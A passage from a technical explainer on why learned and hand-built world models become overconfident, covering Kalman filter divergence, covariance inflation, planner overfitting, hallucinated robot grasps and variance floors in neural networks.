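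Some rollouts are also harder than others from start to finish, which raises the correlation. After Singh removed the differences between rollouts and between steps, an ordinary correlation of 0.42 remained over 368 steps. The disagreement is therefore better at identifying bad rollouts than bad steps within a rollout.

A planner could use a ranking to discard the most doubtful tenth of its imagined futures. But a ranking isn't enough to decide how far to stay from an obstacle, because that requires an error in metres.

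The reward penalty is harder to correct. Raising its weight, λ, isn't enough because the disagreement is not too small by the same factor everywhere. The factor that restores 68% coverage is 6.6 at one step and 31 over 100 steps, so a weight that is right for the first step is nearly five times too small for the whole rollout.

Whether this growth matters depends on what the penalty is for. RWM-U takes its penalty from an earlier method, MOPO, and Singh interprets MOPO's penalty as a bound on the error of a single step. For that purpose, only the one-step shortfall matters, and a larger weight λ could compensate for it. If the penalty should reflect how far the imagined robot has drifted from reality, no single weight will work. Singh also found that correcting the disagreement at each horizon did not change how the rollouts ranked by total penalty. The correction would still change the size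 of the penalties relative to the reward, which affects the policy.

### Rescaling the disagreement

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and multiply its disagreement by a correction factor. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every episode had been the test episode. For comparison, Singh tried a single factor for all horizons.

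| Steps predicted | Coverage with no factor | With one factor for all horizons | With a factor for each horizon | Two-standard-deviation coverage with a factor for each horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |
| Target | 68% | 68% | 68% | 95% |

Rescaling the predicted spread by a separate factor for each horizon brought one-standard-deviation coverage almost exactly to its target, but wider intervals still covered too few outcomes. Over 100 steps, about 16% of outcomes fell outside two standard deviations, when only 5% should have. The errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors are more common than the rescaled spread implies. A system that used the two-standard-deviation interval as a safety margin would exceed it more than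 three times as often as intended.

This test may also overstate how well the method works, because the released model may have been trained on the same episodes. Singh repeated it with newly trained ensembles on episodes excluded from their training. Only 72 of 180 checks came within ten percentage points of the 68% target. The combined coverage over 100 steps was still 67%, because intervals that were too wide offset others that were too narrow. The factors also did not transfer between models, so engineers would have to refit them for each new model.

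### From prediction errors to walking

All these measurements come from one simulated robot, one gait and one small dataset. The released files don't record which data the released model was trained on, so none of its results count as a test on unseen data. Singh's own models can be tested on unseen episodes, but they were trained on only about 0.13% as many transitions as the original team reports using. Singh trained no policies, so the study did not measure how much the miscalibration harms a robot's walking.

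In a later study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies inside several world models and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model of the robot. One world model had five heads and learned from six million transitions generated by that physics model. Its heads disagreed more than the released model's, and the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Over 2,000 updates, the policy learned to end imagined episodes almost at once, shortening them from 228 steps to 1.

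This shows that a penalty on the wrong scale can ruin a policy by being too large as well as too small. It does not measure the harm to RWM-U's own policies, because Singh traced part of the failure to two mistakes in training the new model.

The same study gives more support for using disagreement as a ranking. Singh compared the released model with 18 copies that had been trained slightly further, and ran the original team's walking policy inside each one. Disagreement between the heads during these runs predicted which models would produce walking policies better than the models' eight-step prediction error did. All 18 copies had a lower eight-step error than the released model, but 13 failed to produce policies that walked.

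## Why do hand-built models become overconfident too?

A hand-built model's stated variance can fall far below its actual errors, even though no training loss pushes the variance down. The best-studied case is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking spacecraft and vehicles since the 1960s. The filter combines a hand-built world model with measurements. It calculates its variance from the engineer's assumptions, so the variance doesn't account for anything the model leaves out.

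### How a Kalman filter calculates its variance

Suppose a filter tracks a target's position along a line, using a sensor whose errors have variance R. Before each measurement, the filter has a predicted position x̂ with variance P. When the measurement y arrives, the filter calculates

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x̂ + K(y − x̂)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The gain K is the fraction of the residual y − x̂ by which the estimate moves. If P is much larger than R, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. If P is tiny, K is close to zero and the estimate barely moves.

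The filter then predicts the next position. If the model assumes that the target stands still, the predicted position stays the same and the variance becomes

next P = (1 − K)P + Q

Here Q is the variance of the process noise, which the designer includes to account for whatever the model omits, such as drag or a leaking valve. The filter adds Q at every step, so Q acts as a variance floor that the predicted variance can never fall below.

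The measured value y appears in the formula for the estimate but not in the formulas for the variance, so a filter whose predictions keep missing by ten metres computes the same variance as one whose predictions are perfect.

### A "still" target that moves

Suppose the target moves 0.1 per step, but the model assumes it stands still. The measurement variance is 1, and the filter starts with a diffuse prior, one with a variance so large that the first measurement alone sets the initial estimate.

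With no process noise, the gain and the variance after n measurements are both 1/n, and the estimate is the plain average of all the measurements. After 100 measurements, that average lags behind the target by 0.1 × 99/2 = 4.95. The stated standard deviation is 0.1, so the error is about 50 times as large. The filter also corrects this error very slowly, because each new measurement moves the estimate by only 1% of the residual.

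With constant process noise, the gain settles where each measurement removes as much variance as the next prediction adds. The predicted variance then satisfies P² = Q(P + R). For Q = 0.01, this gives P ≈ 0.105 and a gain K of about 0.095. The lag stops growing at 0.1 × (1 − K)/K ≈ 0.95, when each correction makes up for one step of movement.

| Process variance Q | Gain | Stated standard deviation | Lag | Typical error, including measurement noise |
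|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after 100 measurements | 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 0, after 1,000 measurements | 0.001 | 0.03 | 49.95 | 49.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.074 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

After 100 measurements, a process variance of 0.01 cuts the error to a fifth, but the filter is still overconfident. The lag is three times the stated standard deviation, and only about 7% of estimates, instead of 95%, fall within two stated standard deviations of the truth.

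A Q of 0.01 is too small, although it seems a natural choice because it is the square of the distance the target moves in one step. Process noise represents independent random pushes, which partly cancel out, whereas this target always moves the same way. The stated variance matches the typical squared error only when Q is about 0.074, seven times as large. An engineer would need to know the target's speed to calculate that value, and would then put the speed in the model instead.

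Process noise also makes the estimate less accurate when the model is right. If the target stands still, a filter with Q = 0.074 keeps a random error of about 0.37 however long it runs. Without process noise, the error falls to 0.1 after 100 measurements and continues to shrink.

### Filter divergence in orbit determination

Engineers met this problem when they first used Kalman filters to track spacecraft. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967) call it divergence in *Adaptive Filtering*, a NASA contract report. Very precise tracking data quickly reduced the filter's stated uncertainty, until errors in the equations of motion began to matter. The residuals then grew as the estimate drifted from the spacecraft's actual path. Making the equations more accurate was often impractical, so Jazwinski and Bailie represented the model's errors as random noise.

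They credit Stanley Schmidt, a colleague at the same company, with the first work on the problem. In January 1967, Schmidt used an early variance floor by setting a lower bound in advance on part of the covariance, the table that holds the variance of each estimated quantity and how their errors vary together.

Jazwinski and Bailie wanted the residuals themselves to determine how much noise to add. In the still-target example, their rule becomes

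Q = r² − (P + R), or zero if this is negative

where r is the latest residual, P is the predicted variance without process noise, and P + R is the squared residual that the filter should expect on average. Suppose that the filter without process noise has taken 100 measurements and the next residual is 5. The rule sets Q to about 24, which raises the gain from 0.01 to 0.96, and the estimate jumps almost all the way to the measurement.

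However, one residual is weak evidence. Even with a perfect model, the squared residual exceeds its average about a third of the time, and the rule then adds unnecessary noise. Jazwinski and Bailie accepted this because later measurements bring the variance back down. They rejected estimating Q from all the data so far, because the estimate would settle at a constant and the residuals would start growing again. Their report gives a theoretical case for the rule but no numerical test of it.

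In his paper in *Suboptimal Filtering* (Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues, 1968), Schmidt explained why a filter should favor the measurements when they conflict with its predictions. Engineers can usually put an upper limit on a sensor's error, but the error from a wrong equation of motion can grow for as long as the filter relies on it. If a residual exceeds the limit on the sensor's error, the filter must be giving past data too much weight.

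Schmidt also pointed out that added noise is unsuitable for post-flight analysis, in which engineers study unexplained residuals to find out what their model lacks. A filter that forces the residuals to stay small can destroy that evidence.

Constant process noise may not prevent divergence, even during the flight. *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering* (Hagar, 1973) gives the example of one spacecraft approaching another. The filter assumes a constant closing speed, but gravity changes the true speed at an ever-increasing rate. Process noise keeps the gain above zero, so measurements continue to correct the estimate. But with a fixed gain, the estimate lags the true speed by an amount proportional to how fast that speed is changing. The lag eventually grows past any limit, so constant process noise only delays divergence in this case.

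Hagar also cites a theorem by Jazwinski that if an engineer overstates the initial variance, the process noise and the measurement noise, the stated variance will be at least as large as the true one. But the theorem assumes that the equations of motion are correct. The still target's motion has no randomness, so a process variance of 0.01 overstates the noise, yet the filter is overconfident anyway because its equations of motion are wrong.

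Spacecraft navigators are still working on how to choose Q. In *Precomputing Process Noise Covariance for Onboard Sequential Filters* (2017), Olson, Russell and Carpenter point out that the standard approach can fail when errors in the modelled acceleration change significantly over time. They calculate suitable process noise in advance.

### Covariance inflation in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters estimate uncertainty by running one model many times from slightly different starting states. They call these runs an ensemble too, although the runs don't come from separately trained models. They use the spread of the runs as the predicted variance, which determines how strongly new observations correct the runs.

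*A Monte Carlo Implementation of the Nonlinear Filtering Problem* (Anderson and Anderson, 1999) explains that the spread can become too narrow. Observations then have less and less effect until they are "essentially irrelevant". The paper's filters had this problem even in tests where the forecasting model was perfect. A filter's own approximations, such as its use of a limited number of runs, can therefore cause divergence without any error in the equations.

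Anderson and Anderson's remedy is to multiply the covariance by a factor slightly greater than one before using each set of observations, which forecasters call covariance inflation. In the still-target example, multiplying the predicted variance by 1.105 at every step gives the same steady gain as adding 0.01. They chose multiplication over adding random noise because noise can have undesirable effects in an atmospheric model. Stretching the existing spread tends to keep the runs close to states that the model would reach by itself.

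Inflation can make the variance too large where no observations bring it back down. Anderson (2005), in *Ensemble Tutorial*, warns that unobserved quantities near the top of an atmospheric model can "blow up". If nothing else changes the variance, multiplying it by 1.105 at each step increases it more than 20,000-fold in 100 steps, whereas adding 0.01 at each step raises it by only 1. Inflation also can't restore a spread that has reached zero, so it is not strictly a floor. Forecasters usually choose the factor by trial and error.

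### When every particle is a copy of the same guess

A particle filter represents uncertainty with many weighted guesses at the state, called particles. When a measurement arrives, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the probability density that the particle assigns to that measurement.

Small differences in likelihood compound quickly. Suppose that a target stands still at position 0, the measurement variance is 1, and two particles with equal weights are at 0 and 1. Each measurement typically multiplies the ratio of the first particle's weight to the second's by about 1.65. After 20 measurements, the first particle's weight is typically about 22,000 times the second's.

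To avoid wasting computation on particles with negligible weights, a particle filter periodically resamples, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones. If the model has no process noise, the copies move identically. A thousand particles can therefore become a thousand copies of one guess, which is a degenerate distribution. If the target then moves in a way the model didn't predict, no particle is near enough to follow it.

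Toedter notes in a doctoral thesis on ensemble filters that the weights collapse more readily when the state has many dimensions. Anderson and Anderson describe the underlying difficulty, which is that very few random guesses land near any particular point. In ten dimensions, for example, 99% of a standard Gaussian lies more than 1.6 standard deviations from its centre.

The usual fix is jitter, a small random displacement of each copy. Anderson and Anderson's "kernel filter" has a similar effect because it draws each new member from a narrow Gaussian centred near an old one. They tested it with 40 members on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution switches unpredictably between two regions. One setting controls the variance of the narrow Gaussians as a fraction of the whole ensemble's variance.

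- Below about 0.1, the filter could lose the true state completely, and its errors were then as large as the difference between two randomly chosen states.
- The error was lowest near 0.15.
- Above that, the error rose again because the filter made less use of the information in its own forecast.

The small Gaussians also let the filter keep two hypotheses apart when some members had moved to the wrong region. With observations every 50 steps, the filter's average error was 1.04, compared with 1.28 for a filter that fitted one wide Gaussian to all the members. With observations at every step, the single-Gaussian filter did slightly better.

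### Rejecting correct measurements as outliers

Sensors sometimes fail, so many filters discard any measurement that is too far from the prediction. A common limit is three times the residual's expected standard deviation, √(P + R). This limit depends on the filter's stated variance, P, so an overconfident filter can discard accurate measurements when its own prediction is wrong.

After 100 measurements without process noise, the filter built for a still target has a rejection limit of about 3.0. The next residual will be about 5.05 on average, because the estimate is far behind the target. If the engineer switched the test on then, it would reject about 98% of correct measurements. Each rejection makes the next one more likely, because the estimate stays put while the target keeps moving. With a process variance of 0.01, the average residual is only 1.05 and the limit is about 3.15. The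 filter then rejects about 2% of correct measurements, compared with about 0.3% for a calibrated filter.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), lists accurate covariance as a requirement for this reason, among others. It also recommends safeguards in case the covariance is wrong. Operators should be able to override the rejection test and to reset the covariance without changing the current estimate. Resetting it to a larger value raises the gain and widens the rejection limit, so the filter can start using measurements again. The spacecraft should also carry a backup trajectory that measurements have not altered since the filter started, so that the filter can restart from it.

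The handbook reports that NASA has flown well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and many others, without attributing any failure to this type of filter. That record reflects careful testing and tuning as well as process noise, so it doesn't show how much the process noise contributed.

### Noise in hand-built simulators

A simulator is also a hand-built world model, and engineers often use one to develop a robot's controller before testing it on the robot. A simulator without noise is as overconfident as a model can be, because it assigns each action exactly one outcome. In the 1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to a simulator would help controllers developed in it work in reality (*Noise and The Reality Gap*).

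They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's wheels and sensors, and used an evolutionary algorithm to develop small neural networks that controlled the simulated robot. The two tasks were to move around without hitting obstacles and to approach a lamp. For each task, they ran the algorithm five times with no noise, five times with the noise level measured on the real robot, and five times with double that level. They then transferred the networks to the real robot and scored them out of ten.

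| Task and score | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles: match between simulation and reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoiding obstacles: quality of behaviour in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Approaching a lamp: match between simulation and reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Approaching a lamp: quality of behaviour in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The measured noise level gave the best average on all four scores, but the researchers assigned those scores subjectively, and individual results overlapped. One controller evolved without noise matched reality as well as the average controller evolved with measured noise.

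One controller that was evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where its controller didn't use the sensors. This is an early example of model exploitation, in which a plan looks good only because the model is wrong.

Controllers can also exploit too much noise in a simulator, so excess noise is not always a safe margin. One lamp-seeking controller drove each wheel from a sensor on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the sensors received too little light to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward, and the controller came to depend on them. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered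 from side to side, made little progress and sometimes backed away. Its behavior scored 2 out of 10 for matching the simulation.

Jakobi later proposed simple simulators that model only the features a robot needs for its task and add noise to everything else, so that a controller cannot rely on it. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to simulator settings such as friction, mass and motor strength. Engineers draw new values for each simulated episode instead of fixing one, so the controller has to work across the whole range. Engineers can also add noise to learned simulators.

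Randomising a simulator setting once per episode represents an error that persists throughout the episode. If the simulator's friction is too low, it is too low at every step, and the errors build up in one direction, like those of the filter that assumed a still target. Adding fresh, independent noise at every step can understate this kind of error, even when the noise is the right size for a single step, because the noise partly cancels out over the episode.

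## How does planning turn model error into bad decisions?

The plan that a planner scores highest may be good, or the model may overestimate it, and the predictions alone do not show which. The more plans the planner compares, the more the model tends to overestimate the chosen one.

### The best-looking plan is partly the luckiest

Suppose N plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero. The estimate is right on average for any plan picked in advance, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error. That error averages about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

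If the plans really are equally good, the choice costs nothing, although the result will disappoint. Usually plans differ. Let their true values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, and let the errors have standard deviation s. A plan that looks better than average by m is then really better, on average, by

m × τ² / (τ² + s²)

These are the results for a planner that compares 100 plans, with τ = 1:

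| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

The chosen plan looks better as the model's errors grow. A planner with an accurate estimate of the error size could correct for this. With s = 1, the formula halves the prediction of 3.55 and gives the right answer. But if an overconfident model gives an error estimate of 0.1, the formula reduces the prediction by only 1%, to 3.51.

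Errors are rarely independent in practice. For example, two plans that brake a moment apart share most of their errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate for 1,000 equally good plans falls from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.0.

### When more search makes the choice worse

As long as the model's errors are the same size for every plan, comparing more plans still leads to better choices on average. It may not if the model is less accurate about some plans than others.

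Suppose a car's recordings mostly show it following other vehicles. The model correctly values staying behind the vehicle ahead at 10. The planner also considers N ways of overtaking, each really worth 8. The model's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car overtakes if any of the N estimates exceeds 10, which has probability 1 − Φ(2)^N.

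| Overtaking plans considered | Chance that the car overtakes | Average loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0 |

A planner searches for plans with high estimated value, and the highest estimates tend to be where the model's errors are largest. This is called model exploitation, although the planner does not search for errors.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem planner overfitting. They proved a limit on how much a planner can lose by choosing the policy that looks best in the model:

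loss ≤ loss from considering fewer policies + 2 × largest gap between a policy's predicted and real value

As the planner considers more policies, the first term can only fall and the second can only rise. This is an upper limit, so it shows only that a wider search can do harm. Arumugam and colleagues therefore ran experiments on random decision problems with ten states and two actions, which allow 1,024 policies. They built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short recordings and restricted the planner either by making it give less weight to distant rewards or by forcing some of its actions to be random. With both methods, a moderate restriction gave the best results in the real environment, and the best restriction became weaker as the model improved.

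### Planning away from the data

A planner searches for behaviour better than what was recorded, so it tends to leave the states that the recordings cover. If it departs from the recorded behaviour in 5% of its choices, 64% of its 20-step plans contain at least one departure. After a departure, the model may be predicting from states that the recordings don't cover.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) studied small simulated worlds with exactly known rules. They compared models trained on 10,000 transitions collected by a random policy with a program that a language model had written from the worlds' stated rules.

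| Model | Exact predictions in the familiar range | Exact predictions at ten times that scale | Score when planning through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written from the rules | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |
| Nearest recorded example | 100% | 0% | 5.7 |
| Koopman model (linear in transformed variables) | 75% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Small neural network | 70% | 0% | −2.6 |
| Linear model | 46% | 0% | −7.4 |

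The neural network was nearly as accurate as the Koopman model on familiar inputs but led to far worse decisions. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the negative scores to planners that steered into unseen states. The learned models failed completely at ten times the scale, which fits that explanation but doesn't show how often the planners reached those states.

The same team also used a language model's predictions to plan. The test world was a simulated software project with a backlog, bugs and technical debt. After 12 steps, the score was the amount of work shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt.

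| How the system chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| Looking three steps ahead with the program | 7.5 |
| A simple rule, with no model | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with the language model's predictions | 0.0 |

Planning through the language model did worse than acting at random. In a separate test in this world, its first wrong prediction came at step 1.4 on average, so even a two-step plan would often contain an error.

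However, some of the failure may come from formatting. When the software could not parse the language model's reply as a state, it assumed that the action changed nothing. Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how often this happened, but they argue that their conclusion holds either way. It does for the system as built, but if most replies were unreadable, the result is weak evidence of how well the language model predicts. The test also used only one world and a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

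### Outcomes that no rollout contains

If a model gives a real outcome a probability of zero, generating more rollouts will not expose the mistake.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) proves this with an example in which a planner chooses between two actions that its model gives no chance of success. In reality the first action always fails, but the second succeeds with probability p. The planner simulates N attempts at each action. All 2N attempts fail, so it breaks the tie by choosing the first action, which then fails in reality, as the model predicted.

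With the correct probabilities, the planner would choose the second action if at least one of its N imagined attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 99.5% for p = 0.1 and N = 50. With the faulty model, the chance is zero for any N. Real experience doesn't correct the error either, because the model is perfectly accurate about the only action the system ever takes.

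Rollouts miss dangers for the same reason. A system may never discover a missed opportunity, because it never tries the action. But an action with a missed danger looks safe, so the system tries it and may discover the error only through an accident.

An overconfident Gaussian can give a range of outcomes a nonzero probability so small that a planner sampling from it would practically never see them. Suppose the car's model uses a standard deviation of 0.1 m when the standard deviation of its errors is 0.3 m. Its predictions are off by more than 1 m about once in 1,200 times, but the model gives such an error a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The planner would need about 7 × 10²² samples, on average, to see one.

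Missing outcomes also make failures hard to diagnose. Zhu and colleagues add to their example a third action that always succeeds but that the planner never considers. The system's poor result then comes partly from the planner's narrow search and partly from the model. They proved that records of the system's own behaviour, however long, can't determine how much each contributed. Finding out requires testing the untried action. In 400 pairs of simulated cases that differed only in such an action, testing that action raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

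In other small simulated worlds, Zhu and colleagues tested a system that accepted every change its model predicted would help. Over 11,520 decisions, this did harm in 5.1% of cases. When the system accepted only changes whose predicted gain exceeded a bound on the model's error, the rate fell to 0.3%.

The harm can be much larger in practical tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, requests that required calling software tools. A separate world model suggested a revision to each call and predicted its consequences. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the system used the original call and when it always used the revision.

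| Benchmark | Llama: original | Llama: revision | Qwen: original | Qwen: revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 69.1 | 22.5 | 76.4 | 21.9 |
| API-Bank | 65.0 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 67.5 |
| NexusRaven | 56.3 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 62.6 |

Always following the world model helped in two of the six comparisons and hurt in four, twice by more than 45 percentage points. Since the world model also wrote the revisions, these losses come from poor suggestions as well as poor predictions.

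### Realistic videos and poor choices

A choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their results, so a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how good the decisions based on it will be. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49.5%. A model that predicts 50% for the first and 50.5% for the second is off by only one percentage point, but it ranks them in the wrong order. This mistake does little harm because the actions are nearly equally good. A model can also be wrong about a detail such as the colour of a passing car without affecting any decision.

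In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested whether realistic video predictions lead to good choices. Their planner generates a video for each candidate action and favours the actions whose videos end closest to the goal. The tasks include kicking a ball through gusts of wind, pushing a block with a simulated arm, and moving blocks on a table, in simulation and with real robot recordings. They measured regret, the value lost by not choosing the best action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

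Most of the training videos showed a default action, and the team varied the share that showed anything else. Averaged over four tasks, the regret of an ordinary video model was:

| Share of training videos with other actions | Regret |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 |

More search helped only where the model had enough data. In the simulated table task, considering 128 actions instead of 16 reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30 when 5% of the videos showed other actions. At 0.5%, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77, so the extra search no longer helped, though it was not clearly harmful as in the overtaking example. Averaging more videos per action also did little at 0.5%, because averaging reduces random variation but not systematic error. Retraining with 300 added videos of the missing actions did help, and combined with the team's other corrections, it cut regret from 0.73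 to 0.29.

Video quality did not identify the good decisions. Kim and colleagues scored each video with PSNR, a standard measure of how closely its pixels match the real recording. The 22% of decisions with the best PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The team also tested the decisions with its own score, which combines the model's estimated error with how well the training data cover the actions. The 22% that passed had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

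Most of these experiments used a small model with 28 million parameters. The team's score also separated good decisions from bad ones on CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, where regret was 0.016 for the good decisions and 0.245 for the bad ones.

### Failed grasps that look successful

*WorldOracle* (2026) compares robot video models with real recordings. Each model receives the first images and the arm movements from a real run and has to generate the rest of the video. *WorldOracle* found that all seven models tested could produce plausible videos with the wrong outcome, even when the arm moved correctly.

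O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, describes a case in which a real arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting the fruit. A planner that relied on such a video would treat a bad grasp as a good one. On one set of recordings, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but only 45.4 for the object it handled.

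O'Shei suggests that the models learn to expect success because their training data mostly show successful demonstrations. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) offers some support. Adding recordings of failed contact with a closed gripper to a model's training data reduced its error in predicting the object's path in such cases by 18%, from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels. Most of the error remained, so a shortage of failures in the data is probably not the whole explanation.

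The same study tested 100 pairs of runs, with both runs in each pair starting from the same image but using different actions. A planner needs to predict the difference between the two futures to choose between actions. Before it was trained on failures, Cosmos 3 Nano predicted this difference less accurately than a static baseline did. The training reduced its error by about 40%.

Video models can also show the same outcome for two similar starting scenes that should end differently. *The Flip Test* (2026) tests 11 models on such pairs. In one pair, seven models showed a ball dropping through a pipe in both scenes, and only two got both outcomes right. In two other pairs, nine models showed the same outcome twice.

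A planner that picks the best-looking video will tend to pick the errors that exaggerate success, although not all errors do. In one *WorldFailBench* (2026) example, a robot failed while placing the third bowl in a stack, but the model showed it failing to pick up the first. In another, the model correctly reproduced a robot's mistake of moving a block by hand instead of using a hammer.

A single wrong video does not show that a model is overconfident. If the model showed the fruit slipping away in half of its videos of that grasp, a planner that generated several would at least detect the risk.

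### Wrong predictions on the road

DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, reports that Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis in 2025 because their software misjudged a vehicle's path. It says Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 driverless cars because they misjudged risks and braked hard unnecessarily, sometimes causing collisions and injuries.

Failures that look the same from outside a car can have different causes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some might drive into closed construction zones at speed. According to DoNews, a car might do this because it failed to recognise the closure, or because it prioritised avoiding another risk. The first is closer to a perception fault and the second to a planning fault.

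None of these recalls shows that the software was overconfident, because a calibrated model also makes wrong predictions. Showing that would require the probabilities the software gave to each possible path across many similar situations, and the column doesn't report them.

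## What is a variance floor, and how is it built into a model?

In a neural network, the variance floor (the lower limit on the predicted variance) is part of the formula that turns the network's raw output into a variance. This formula affects both how the network trains and how wide its predictions are.

### Variance flooring in speech recognition

Speech engineers were already using variance floors in the 1990s. Their systems described each part of a word with a mixture of Gaussians over acoustic measurements. If a sound occurred only a few times in the recordings, its measurements could happen to lie close together, making the estimated variance far too small. The system would then give a very low probability to the same sound spoken slightly differently.

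According to the manual for HTK, a toolkit for building such systems, a floor is often necessary when many models are trained on limited data. HTK can set the floor to a fraction of the variance of the whole training set. If that fraction is 1%, for example, no standard deviation in a model can fall below a tenth of the training set's.

Melin and Lindberg (1999), in *Variance Flooring, Scaling and Tying for Text-Dependent Speaker Verification*, tested floors in systems that check whether a telephone caller is who they claim to be. Each customer had supplied between about 12 seconds and a minute of spoken digits. A reference model, trained on many other speakers, had a matching variance s² for every variance σ² in the customer's model. After each round of training, Melin and Lindberg enforced

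σ² ≥ γs²

Melin and Lindberg chose the factor γ on a separate set of recordings, and the best value was 1.1. With the floor, the equal error rate averaged 3.95% over three test sets. This is the error rate when the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine callers. Copying the reference variances without any training was only slightly worse, at 4.22%, and they note that copying is much simpler.

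A factor of 1.1 means that every variance in a customer's model was larger than the corresponding variance for a group of speakers, even though one voice should vary less than many. This is probably because the customer's means also came from very little speech, so the variances had to cover errors in the means. The same research group had found in an earlier study that a separate floor for each Gaussian and each measurement worked better than shared floors.

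Engineers can raise a speech model's variances after a round of training because the model stores each one as a number. A neural network instead computes a new variance for every input, so the floor has to be part of that computation, and the training gradients have to pass through it.

### Hard limits

The simplest floor replaces any variance below a limit m with m itself. If the network's raw variance is v, the model states

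σ² = max(v, m)

and the gradient of the loss L with respect to the raw variance is

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂σ² if v > m, and 0 if v < m

garage, a software library for reinforcement learning, offers a hard limit of this kind on the standard deviation.

Once the predicted variance v is below the floor m, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so training stops pushing it down. The floor also keeps the Gaussian loss from falling below ½ log m, so the model can't keep reducing its loss without limit by memorising outcomes. Because the gradient for the mean grows as the variance shrinks, the floor limits how much weight any one recording can have in training the mean.

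However, a hard limit blocks corrections in both directions. Suppose the car's floor is 0.09 m², its raw variance in some situation is 0.01 m², and the vehicle ahead turns out to be 1 m from its predicted position. The gradient with respect to the stated variance is (0.09 − 1)/(2 × 0.09²) ≈ −56, a strong push towards a larger variance, but none of it reaches the raw variance. The stated variance will stay at 0.09 m² in that situation unless training on other situations raises the raw variance above the floor, which is possible because all situations share the same network weights.

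### Added constants and other smooth limits

A second method is to make the raw variance positive and add a constant:

σ² = softplus(z) + m, where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

Here z is the network's raw output, which can be any number. The softplus function is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. Its slope is

∂σ²/∂z = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This slope is always above zero, so some correction gets through, but it can be weak. At z = −5, the slope is only 0.007.

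Abbas and colleagues built their learned variance this way, with a constant of 0.000001. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) keeps each standard deviation between softplus(−S) and softplus(S). If S is 5, the limits are 0.0067 and 5.0067. The limits are there to help prove how fast the gradient of the log-density can grow, and the proof also relies on the bounded slope of softplus.

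An added constant raises every variance, including those already above the floor. If the constant is present during training, the network can compensate by learning to output a smaller variance, such as 0.07 m² when the errors have a variance of 0.16 m² and the constant is 0.09 m². If an engineer adds the constant after training, the predicted variance becomes 0.25 m², and the standard deviation rises from 0.4 m to 0.5 m. The process noise in a Kalman filter is also an added constant, but no training compensates for it.

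A scaled sigmoid sets a floor a and a ceiling b in one formula:

σ² = a + (b − a) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

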